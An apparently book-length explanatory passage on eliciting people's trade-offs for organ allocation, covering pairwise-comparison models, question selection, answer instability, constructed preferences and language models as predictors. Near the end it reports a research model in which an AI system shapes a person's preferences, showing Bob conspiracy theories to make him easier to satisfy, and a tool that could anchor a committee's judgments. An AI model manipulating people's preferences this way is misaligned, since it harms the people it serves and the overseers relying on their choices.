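The size of the saving depends on favourable assumptions. The algorithm picked its own questions, and Flanigan and Si note that randomly chosen ones might benefit less. The simulated people also reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, whereas real people might say they can't decide just to avoid the effort. McElfresh and colleagues' participants may have tossed the coin for a better reason, that choosing seemed unfair. But the algorithm would also wrongly treat that answer as a sign that they found the considerations closely balanced or unimportant.

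## Learning trade-offs from a person's choices

Even if a linear utility function fits Ruth's preferences, a machine still has to find her weights. Few people can state their weights as numbers, so the standard approach is to give her a series of pairwise comparisons and work out which weights could have produced her answers.

The examples here use Ruth's initial rate of 3 life years per dependant. Asking her the same questions after a briefing would give her informed rate instead.

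### From two answers to a range

Ruth's choice of patient B over patient A shows only that her rate *r* is above 2. Suppose the machine next asks her to choose between patient D, who would gain 10 years and has one dependant, and patient E, who would gain 14 years and has none. D scores 10 + *r* and E scores 14, so D scores higher only if *r* is above 4. Ruth picks E, so her rate must lie between 2 and 4.

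A third question with its threshold at 3 would halve the range again. After seven halvings, the range would be narrower than a week of life. But nobody answers consistently enough for that, and one careless answer would permanently confine the search to the wrong half.

### Allowing for mistakes

The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as partly random. It dates from 1952, and people also use it to rate sports teams from their results. Applied to the kidney, it gives

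P(choose B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(B) − u(A)))

If the patients' scores tie, the person is equally likely to choose either. A lead of 2 points raises the probability of choosing the leading patient to 88%, and a lead of 4 points raises it to 98%. The machine then searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. The table shows this calculation for Ruth's two answers, with a life year worth one point.

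| Rate | Chance of choosing B over A | Chance of choosing E over D | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 95% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 64% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 27% | 27% |

The best estimate is just under 3. Rates below 2 or above 4 are now less likely but still possible, so later answers can correct an early mistake.

The formula follows from assuming that Ruth perceives a patient's true score plus a new random error each time she considers that patient. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two errors follows the S-shaped logistic curve. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, treat this model as one of a family. Another, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses normally distributed errors.

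The basic formula also assumes that errors are equally large for every question. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) drops this assumption by dividing the gap in scores by a noise scale that can vary. Choices then determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale. Suppose Ruth answered both questions many times and chose B 88% of the time and E 73% of the time. A rate of 3 with a noise scale of 1 for both questions and a rate of 3.5 with noise scales of 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second fit her choices equally well.

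When the assumption holds, a person's mistakes help reveal how strong her preferences are. If Ruth never erred, asking her about A and B a hundred times would show only that her rate is above 2. If she errs as the formula predicts, choosing B 88% of the time shows that B leads by 2 points, so her rate is 3. Ge and colleagues make the general point that modeling noise this precisely extracts more information from each question.

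Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the frequency of a choice measures the strength of a preference. Almost everyone would prefer a chatbot answer with a spelling error corrected, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. As an alternative, they asked five people how much they would pay to improve a response, for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. The amounts clustered more tightly than a logistic curve would predict. This is weak evidence against the model, because the amounts come from many different pairs and the model's curve describes errors on a single pair.

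The spelling example is more persuasive and has a counterpart in the kidney case. If two patients are identical except that one would gain 12 years and the other 11, Ruth will almost always pick the first. Bradley–Terry predicts she would do so only 73% of the time. A machine trained on many such pairs would overstate the value of a life year and therefore understate her rate.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two more ways people violate the model. Their choices can form cycles, as with patients X, Y and Z, and different people can have different preferences. Suppose half of a group has a rate of 1 and the other half a rate of 5. A question with its threshold at 3 splits the group evenly, and pooling the answers could make the group look like one undecided person with a rate of 3. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this but requires asking each person more questions.

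### Choosing the next question

With more than two features, the machine has to search in several directions at once. If Ruth prefers option *x* to option *y*, and she makes no mistakes, her weights must satisfy

*w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂) + … + *w*ₐ(*x*ₐ − *y*ₐ) > 0

where *d* is the number of features and the last term is for feature *d*. Since only the ratios of the weights matter, the machine can make them add up to 1. With three features, the possible weights then form a triangle. Each answer draws a straight line across the triangle and rules out everything on one side. With more features the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and researchers call this a cutting-plane method.

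A good question rules out a large part of the remaining space of possible preferences, whatever the person answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a framework for designing such questions. Its criteria include that neither option should be better in every respect and that both answers should be about equally likely. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) derives the second criterion by showing that the pairwise question expected to remove the most volume from this space is one where each answer has a 50% probability under the model.

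That rule has an awkward loophole, which *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out. A choice between two identical options is also 50/50, and the answer reveals nothing. A better rule is to maximise information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given the weights)

H measures uncertainty and equals 1 bit when a question's two answers are equally likely. The machine's uncertainty about the answer should come only from its uncertainty about the weights. Suppose it assigns equal probability to rates of 1 and 5 and uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

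| Question | Chance of choosing the second patient at rate 1 | At rate 5 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical patients | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 13 years, or 10 years and one dependant | 12% | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 18 years, or 6 years and four dependants | Under 1% | Over 99% | 1.00 bits |

Beforehand, the machine assigns roughly even odds to the possible answers to each of the three questions, but the answer to the last one will almost certainly show which rate is right. However, the calculation assumes linearity, so someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependants would answer the last question quite differently from what the formula predicts.

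*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules using simulated users and real people who judged the behaviour of robots and cars. Questions chosen for information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and the machine learned faster. The volume rule produced several questions whose options people could not tell apart.

Selecting questions strategically can also backfire, because each question depends on what the machine has inferred so far. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who violated the assumptions of active learning and compared strategically selected questions with random ones. Some simulated people changed how they weighted the features partway through. With five features, the better of two selection methods usually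 recovered. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

When the simulated people used if-then rules and the machine assumed a weighted sum, chosen questions had little or no advantage. Chosen questions still helped when the noise came from people misjudging the difference between two options, which is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but they rarely helped when people's weights varied from one question to the next. This second kind of noise matters in practice because real people sometimes change their weights between sessions.

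### How many questions are enough

A simple counting argument gives a lower limit. Suppose each question has three possible answers: the first option, the second, or too close to call. Then *Q* questions can produce at most 3^*Q* different records of answers. The number of distinguishable sets of weights grows in proportion to (1/error)^(*d* − 1), where *d* is the number of features and the error is how far off the machine's estimate may be. If two distinguishable sets of weights produce the same record, the machine must get at least one of them wrong. It therefore needs on the order of

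*d* × log(1/error)

questions in the worst case. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, give this proof. Ge and colleagues come close to the limit with a method that finds the weights one direction at a time by repeated halving. Precision is cheap under their method, since halving the error takes roughly one more question per feature.

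Both results assume that people answer without mistakes. To handle mistakes, Ge and colleagues propose repeating each question and taking the majority answer. This takes many repetitions when the options are close. If Ruth has a 60% chance of picking the patient she really prefers, the majority of three answers is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time. A person who is asked the same question 25 times will also remember earlier answers, so the errors will not be independent.

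The method must also be able to choose which pairs the person compares. Ge and colleagues prove that if someone else chooses the pairs, even an unlimited number of error-free answers may not be enough to find the weights. In their example, one option in every pair is better on all features. A machine could predict every held-out answer from such pairs correctly without learning anything about how the person trades one feature for another.

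If utility is not assumed to be linear, the number of questions can become impractically large. Zilberstein and colleagues consider monotone utility functions, in which more of a good thing never makes an option worse. They prove that finding the outcome with the highest total utility for just two people with arbitrary monotone functions can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features.

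The proof uses outcomes that are good on half of the features and have nothing on the other half. There are 20 such outcomes for six features, 184,756 for 20 features, and about 138 billion for 40 features. Each outcome has something that every other one lacks, so monotonicity does not rank any of them above another. A person could approve of any subset of these outcomes, and in the worst case, finding one that both people approve of requires searching much of the list.

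This is a good reason to assume some structure, but not linear utility in particular. An additive function that gives each feature five steps instead of one weight is a linear function with five times as many features, so it takes roughly five times as many questions to learn.

### Patients or policies

Most of the studies discussed so far ask people to choose between patients. US transplant officials used a related approach to set priorities under continuous distribution, a system that already covers lungs and may cover hearts. They invited people to compare pairs of patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more for a patient's priority, all else being equal.

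Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. The distance a donor heart travels matters to most people only because a heart lasts less than four hours outside the body and a wider search can find a patient who would benefit more. Anyone who says how much distance should count has to guess at both effects, but a simulation can estimate them. The researchers therefore ask people only what the whole system should achieve and leave the rules for ranking patients to a computer.

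Comparing policies would also let Ruth express her wish to divide kidneys equally between north and south. But a linear utility function would still distort that wish, because giving weight to the north's share means a larger northern share is always better, and she wants exactly half.

Asking only about outcomes has its own drawback. Some people interviewed about kidney allocation saw waiting time as a place in a queue, which gives the patient at the front a claim that others should respect. Two policies can have the same totals even if one routinely lets people jump the queue, and a person who objects to that can't express the objection by comparing totals.

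### Forty questions about heart transplants

The researchers worked with clinical experts to choose six objectives for the US heart transplant system. The table shows the objectives with one of the pairs from the study's interface. The last column gives the average weights the study found.

| Objective | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
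| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles | 0.04 |

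The interface also showed the percentages as numbers of people, such as 692 fewer deaths a year under option B. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call", and could explain their answer in writing.

The method first asks up to 30 questions, each of which cuts through the middle of the set of weights that are still possible, in the direction where they are least certain. If the result is not precise enough, the method lists millions of candidate outcomes, has the person rank a small sample, and discards every candidate that the ranking shows cannot be the favourite. The candidates are arranged so that a person's favourite has the same proportions as their weights, so identifying the favourite also identifies the weights. In simulations with six features, this method took about as many questions as Ge and colleagues' method and had 30% less error when answers were noisy. Random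 questions failed to reach the target within 250 questions.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study, answering between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who gave up after about eight questions on average. Those who finished were an unusual group, as 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. They may also have been more patient than most people, or have had preferences that were easier to express in this form.

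The average weights apply to objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Life years originally ran from 5 to 22 and survival on the list from 50% to 100%, so at the average weights, one extra life year per heart was worth about four percentage points of survival. Individuals' weights varied a good deal, and the weight on survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

After the method had learned each person's weights, the researchers asked that person ten more questions with randomly chosen options and checked how many answers the weights predicted.

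| An answer counts as predicted if | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen option scores higher | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| It scores higher, or at most 0.05 lower | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| It scores higher, or at most 0.1 lower | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The second column leaves out the 12 of 260 answers in which people said the options were too close to call. Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so the strict test counts these answers as errors even when the scores are nearly equal. If the aim is to predict definite choices, leaving them out is reasonable, and 80.0% is the fairest summary of how well the weights predict.

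The 93.6% comes from a much weaker test, because it counts many wrong predictions as right. With the average weights, option B in the earlier table scores about 0.08 higher than option A. If a participant with those weights had chosen A, the prediction would have been wrong but would still have passed at a tolerance of 0.1, even though the options differ by 692 deaths a year. A machine that scored every pair as a tie would pass every time. The figure does show that about two thirds of the wrong predictions about definite choices were on pairs that the machine scored as close, where mistakes are to be expected under the Bradley–Terry model.

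The study does not report how often participants contradicted themselves, so the other 20% of definite answers could reflect inconsistent people or an unsuitable formula. Either explanation undermines the mathematical guarantee that the learned weights would be within 0.05 of the true ones, because it assumes that people answer consistently and have linear preferences. The ten extra questions also came straight after the first forty, so they test whether the weights predict more answers of the same kind, not what people would choose after a briefing.

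### Whether explanations helped language models

Written explanations could reveal thresholds and other rules that a weighted sum misses. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore gave three language models the earlier answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had written explanations, and had the models predict the ten extra answers. Linear utility predicted 82.3% of these participants' answers.

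| Language model | Answers and explanations only | With the linear weights and prediction added | Used only when the linear scores were close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

No model beat the weighted sum, but the differences are small. Thirteen people gave 130 answers, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers. For the last column, the researchers used the weighted sum's prediction whenever the two scores differed by more than 0.1, so the models could differ from it only on close pairs. On those pairs, the models got between six and ten fewer answers right than the weighted sum did. Explanations ought to help most on close pairs, but the models apparently overrode correct predictions because of them.

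All three models are small or inexpensive. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as OpenAI's lower tier, less capable than its flagship GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might make better use of the same explanations. The earlier questions also favoured the weighted sum, because the method had chosen them to estimate linear weights, not to detect thresholds. The comparison supports using linear utility rather than these particular models, but it is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear.

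### From weights to a transplant policy

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights, one of several ways to combine them, and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. For each period in the training data, a program computed the best allocation using complete information about which patients and hearts would arrive. A neural network then learned to imitate those decisions without that information. The researchers trained the policy on US records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of April to December.

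| | Current policy | Life years only | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survive a year on the list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
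| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Learned utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of perfect foresight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy beats the current one on everything except distance. If the simulation is right, anyone who does not care a great deal about distance should prefer the optimised policy, however they weigh the other factors. The simulation depends on statistical estimates of how long each patient would live with and without a given heart.

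The headline ratios of 0.66 and 0.95 are less reliable. A utility function has no natural zero, so adding 0.5 to every score would not change any choices, but it would raise the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.84. The researchers also scored the policies with the same learned utility they used to train the new policy. The scores therefore show that the optimisation worked, but not that the utility function represents what people want.

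The policy in the second column ignores the survey and gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, yet it scores 0.92. Compared with this policy, the optimised policy gains about 0.1 fewer life years per heart but raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by more than five points. Whether that exchange is worth making depends on people's trade-off rates, and the two policies' scores differ by only 0.011, a ninth of the margin allowed in the most lenient accuracy test.

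Zilberstein and colleagues do not report asking participants which of these policies they preferred. This would have been easy to check, because each policy produces six figures of the same kind that participants had already compared about forty times.

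## Answers that change from one day to the next

Zilberstein and colleagues' method wrongly predicted about a fifth of people's definite choices between heart-transplant outcomes, but some of those people might have chosen differently a day later. People can change their answers because they learn something new, because they cannot rank the options, or for no obvious reason. Two studies of kidney allocation measured how often answers change by asking the same people the same questions over about two weeks.

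### Asking again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues invited people to five online sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons between imaginary patients with eight listed features, including child dependants, life years gained, drinking habits and violent crimes. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides at random to make these comparisons harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. The results are from the 404, who may be more careful than the people who dropped out.

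Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picked the same patient in eight showings out of ten has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across questions. It was lowest on two questions where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher where the features were split evenly, two against two or four against four.

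This measure makes inconsistent people look a little steadier than they are. A person who tossed a coin at each of six showings would have an average stability of 66%, because they would usually pick one patient more often by luck.

The earlier study, by Boerstler and colleagues, had more sessions but fewer people. Participants could attend up to ten sessions, and the researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 answered all six questions the same way every time.

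Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason participants' answers changed. They had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial questions, they also took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question). The number of features that differed between the patients mattered little, since one easy question had as many differences as the controversial ones.

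People changed their answers most often when the two patients had similar scores under the person's own weights. This finding is partly circular in Boerstler and colleagues' analysis, because they estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, and changing an answer about a pair pulls that pair's estimated scores together. Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating weights only from the other questions, and they found the same pattern.

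### Whether the rule changes too

A person can change an answer without changing how they decide. To look for changes in the decision rule, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate weighted-sum model to each session's answers. They then measured how often pairs of these models agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, with a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa. They call this measure "model stability".

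Two models fitted to the same person's answers can disagree even if the person's rule never changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect with simulated participants who followed a fixed list of priorities and never made a mistake. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6% of all possible pairs. For real participants the figure was 79.6%, so small samples could account for more than half of the disagreement. The rest could come from mistakes or from changes in people's rules.

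Models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six percentage points less than models of the same person on different days. This comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves, because the researchers fitted each model in the between-person comparison to all of that person's sessions, which makes it less noisy than a model of a single session.

In the later study, model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew. This is better evidence of real change, because small samples would cause as much disagreement after two days as after eight. However, the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

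Keswani and colleagues then divided the 404 participants into four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features and changed little |
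| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

The researchers split people at the median, so "unstable" means only less stable than half of the participants. Their formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the scores for each consecutive pair of sessions, so unless they adjusted for attendance, people who came to three sessions would tend to look less stable than people who came to five.

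They trained three kinds of model to predict the answers:

- a neural network that scores each patient and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference
- a neural network that predicts the choice directly
- GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained further on half of everybody's answers pooled together

The first two kinds of model learned from one person at a time. The Bradley–Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group in the bottom row than for the one in the top row, and the other network showed a similar gap. GPT-2, which learned from pooled answers, had a gap of only 5 points but made more errors than the other two in every group, probably because pooling hides the differences between people.

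Predictions for the least stable group also got worse with time. When the researchers trained the Bradley–Terry network on one session and tested it on later ones, in three of four cases its error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training. For these people, a machine that was initially accurate would need new answers from them to stay accurate.

### The accuracy ceiling

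Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to a question with probability *p*, which is at least one half. A machine that always names that answer is right with probability *p*. A machine that names it only a share *q* of the time is right with probability

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

which is never more than *p*. If *p* is 0.9, no predictor can average above 90% on that question, and this limit is the accuracy ceiling. For a whole test, the ceiling is the average of *p* over all the questions.

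Ruth's own answers match each other less often than that. Two sittings agree if she gives her usual answer both times or her unusual answer both times, which happens with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

| Chance of the usual answer | Accuracy ceiling | Agreement between two sittings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 94% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% |

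A machine that repeated Ruth's last answer would predict her next one correctly 82% of the time, and a machine that always gave her usual answer would do so 90% of the time. So a machine can predict her answers better than her previous answer does, without any special insight into her values.

These calculations assume that each answer is an independent draw with the same probability, and that the machine has no information about the particular occasion. If Ruth remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, her answers will match more often, and a researcher who estimates the ceiling from those matches will set it too high. If her mood changes from day to day, a machine given her other answers from the same day might do better than 90%.

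A lasting change of mind violates the assumption. Suppose Ruth picks patient B in the first five sittings and patient A in the next five. Her stability is 50%, the lowest possible, yet a machine given the date of the change could predict all ten answers. A machine trained only on the first five answers would get the next five wrong.

Keswani and colleagues found instability of 6–20% in answers to their six repeated questions, which implies ceilings of about 80–94% for those questions. Other questions could have quite different ceilings, since the researchers picked these six to vary in difficulty.

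### Constructed or discovered

Calling the changes noise assumes that Ruth has a fixed preference that her answers sometimes miss, which many psychologists doubt. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes the view that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The evidence comes partly from preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet.

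Ruth might likewise pick B when she compares the patients directly, but give A the higher score when she rates each one alone. If she answered both ways consistently, repeating either question would not reveal the conflict. A machine could reproduce either ranking with high accuracy, and which one it learned would depend on how the researchers asked her.

A person's answers can be consistent with one another even when their starting point is arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, such as wine and computer accessories. They first asked each student whether they would buy the product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they asked for the most the student would pay, and some of these answers led to real purchases. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered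 an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

In a second experiment, 132 people heard a sample of an unpleasant noise and named the payment they would want for listening to it. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. Hearing more of the noise did not weaken the effect. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated this experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect, so the original figures may exaggerate how arbitrary people's prices are.

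If trade-offs between patients work the same way, Ruth could settle on a higher rate after first being asked whether a dependant is worth nine life years than after being asked about one. If she then applied that rate consistently, her answers would be stable and a machine could predict them well, but the rate would still depend on a number the researchers picked. High stability is therefore weak evidence that a preference existed before anyone asked about it. However, the experiments concerned prices, and people may hold firmer views about who should receive a kidney than about what a keyboard is worth.

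The economist Charles Plott gave the best-known reply in the 1990s with his "discovered preference hypothesis". He argued that people have stable preferences, but that their choices reveal them only after practice, with feedback and a reason to take care. In his view, early answers are noisy because people are still finding out what they want. Real incentives alone are not always enough. In 1979, Plott and David Grether tried to eliminate preference reversals by using real money, but the reversals persisted.

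Researchers could test the two views by giving people different starting points and plenty of practice. Their answers should converge if they are discovering a preference, but could settle in different places if they are constructing one. Neither kidney study did this. Noise around stable weights would explain the tendency to waver on close calls, but so would noise around weights that Ruth had made up during the first session. The kidney questions also lack the feedback that Plott thought people need, since the patients are imaginary and nobody learns how they fared.

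### Which changes are mistakes

Suppose Ruth picks B throughout the first week and A throughout the second, and learns nothing new in between. All the explanations in the table fit her choices equally well.

| What Ruth wants | How she decides | Which choice is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Each dependant counts as 3 years | Carefully in week one, carelessly in week two | A |
| Each dependant counts as 1 year | Carelessly in week one, carefully in week two | B |
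| 3 years in week one, 1 year in week two | Carefully throughout | Neither |
| Nothing in particular | By a habit that switches after a week | Neither |
| The reverse of whatever she picks | By always picking what she wants least | Both |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and just output the behaviour.

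Asking Ruth more questions narrows the range of her possible rates only if the machine already has a rough model of how she makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that is given what a person would do in every possible situation, and without such a model it still cannot infer what the person wants.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here, even though the last two rows of the table look contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and an account like "she wants nothing and acts out of habit" needs hardly any more. A realistic account is probably longer, because it must also specify which biases Ruth has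 and how strong they are. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. The two researchers conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and support this with evidence about the complexity of human biases. But the basic theorem does not depend on either point.

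Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People must already rely on such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model includes the assumption that people choose the option they prefer more often than not, which rules out the last row of the table but does not decide between the first three. To decide between those, a machine might assume that Ruth's answers when rested count for more than her answers when tired. If that assumption is wrong, the machine will be confidently wrong about what she wants.

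Another reply is to ask Ruth why she changed her answer. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons for this purpose, since they could not tell from choices alone why their participants had changed. "I was counting the dependants twice" suggests a mistake, while "I decided that a longer life matters more" suggests a change of values. But using her explanation still requires assuming that it is accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values can vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

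People's accounts of their decisions can also differ from what their choices suggest. At the end of the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked those who had completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these reports and the models fitted to their choices was largest among people with stable answers. These people listed more features than the models showed them using, perhaps because they considered some features that rarely changed their choice.

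A third possibility is to look at how a decision comes about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want to win, and expect to because few hands could beat hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. She acts the same way in both cases, but if she were a computer program, reading her code could show whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour. We would still need to know what the program's variables stand for, and nobody can read a human brain in that way.

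The theorem rules out a method that needs no assumptions, but few people building a kidney-allocation tool would insist on one. The practical difficulty is that reasonable assumptions can conflict. The people with the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. Fatigue should build up during a session and wear off before the next, while a settled view should last, so comparing the end of each session with the start of the next might help tell them apart. Growing boredom with the whole study would be harder to rule out.

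### The earlier answer, the later one or neither

How a machine should treat a changed answer depends on what caused the change. Suppose Ruth has answered the same question nine times. If each answer has a 90% chance of being her usual one, following only the latest answer goes against her usual choice 10% of the time, while following the majority does so about 0.1% of the time. But if she picked B six times, then changed her mind for good and picked A three times, the majority is out of date and the machine should follow her latest answer.

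A later answer should count for more only if something besides its timing supports it. Ruth's choice after learning about the carers was better informed than her first one. If she changes her answer without new information, the change needs other support, such as a reason she still accepts when someone repeats it to her a week later. If she has no such reason and keeps switching, neither answer is a good guide, and the hospital needs a fallback such as waiting time.

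Following the later answer becomes risky when the machine can influence it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically model a person whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI system does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who does not want to see them but would become a believer and want more if he did. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises his total score over three or more steps, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will show him the theories and make him a believer.

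Always following the earlier preferences causes other problems. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him a believer and draw him back if he began to doubt them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

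Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious drawback in each. The table gives six of them.

| Whose preferences the system serves | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
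| Those the person would have had without the system | It cannot help the person to develop better ones |
| One specially chosen set, such as idealised preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All of the person's possible preferences, acting only if none of them favours inaction | It may never be able to act |

The last objective is the safest against manipulation, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. Inaction is good for Bob, but in a hospital it would waste the kidney. The examples are deliberately simple and show that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change, and they note that choosing an objective is difficult even then.

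A kidney-allocation tool could influence people without anybody intending it. If a hospital committee saw the tool's recommendation before judging each pair of patients, the recommendation could act as an anchor, like the digits of a social security number. If the hospital then retrained the tool on the committee's choices, the tool would partly be learning from its own earlier output. The hospital could check for this by having some members judge the same pairs without seeing the recommendations. If the two groups' answers came to differ, the tool would be changing the preferences it was meant to reproduce. Its high agreement with the members who saw its recommendations would then no longer be good evidence that it had learned what they wanted.

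## Language models as predictors of human choices

A language model can choose between patient A and patient B before anyone has asked Ruth any questions. It may have learned how people make trade-offs from the vast amount of human writing it was trained on, so it may not need the pairwise comparisons that a weighted sum requires. Some researchers test this by asking a model who should get the kidney and comparing its decisions with a population's. Others give a model information about one person and ask what that person would choose. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, because Ruth's answer may differ from the population's usual one.

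### Default priorities

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested eight language models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, on 14 of the questions from McElfresh and colleagues' study. The patients differed in age, daily drinks and number of dependants. Nine questions varied one feature, and five set features against each other. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

The models agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched human preferences less well on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, unlike most people. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but disagreed with most people when age or drinking differed too.

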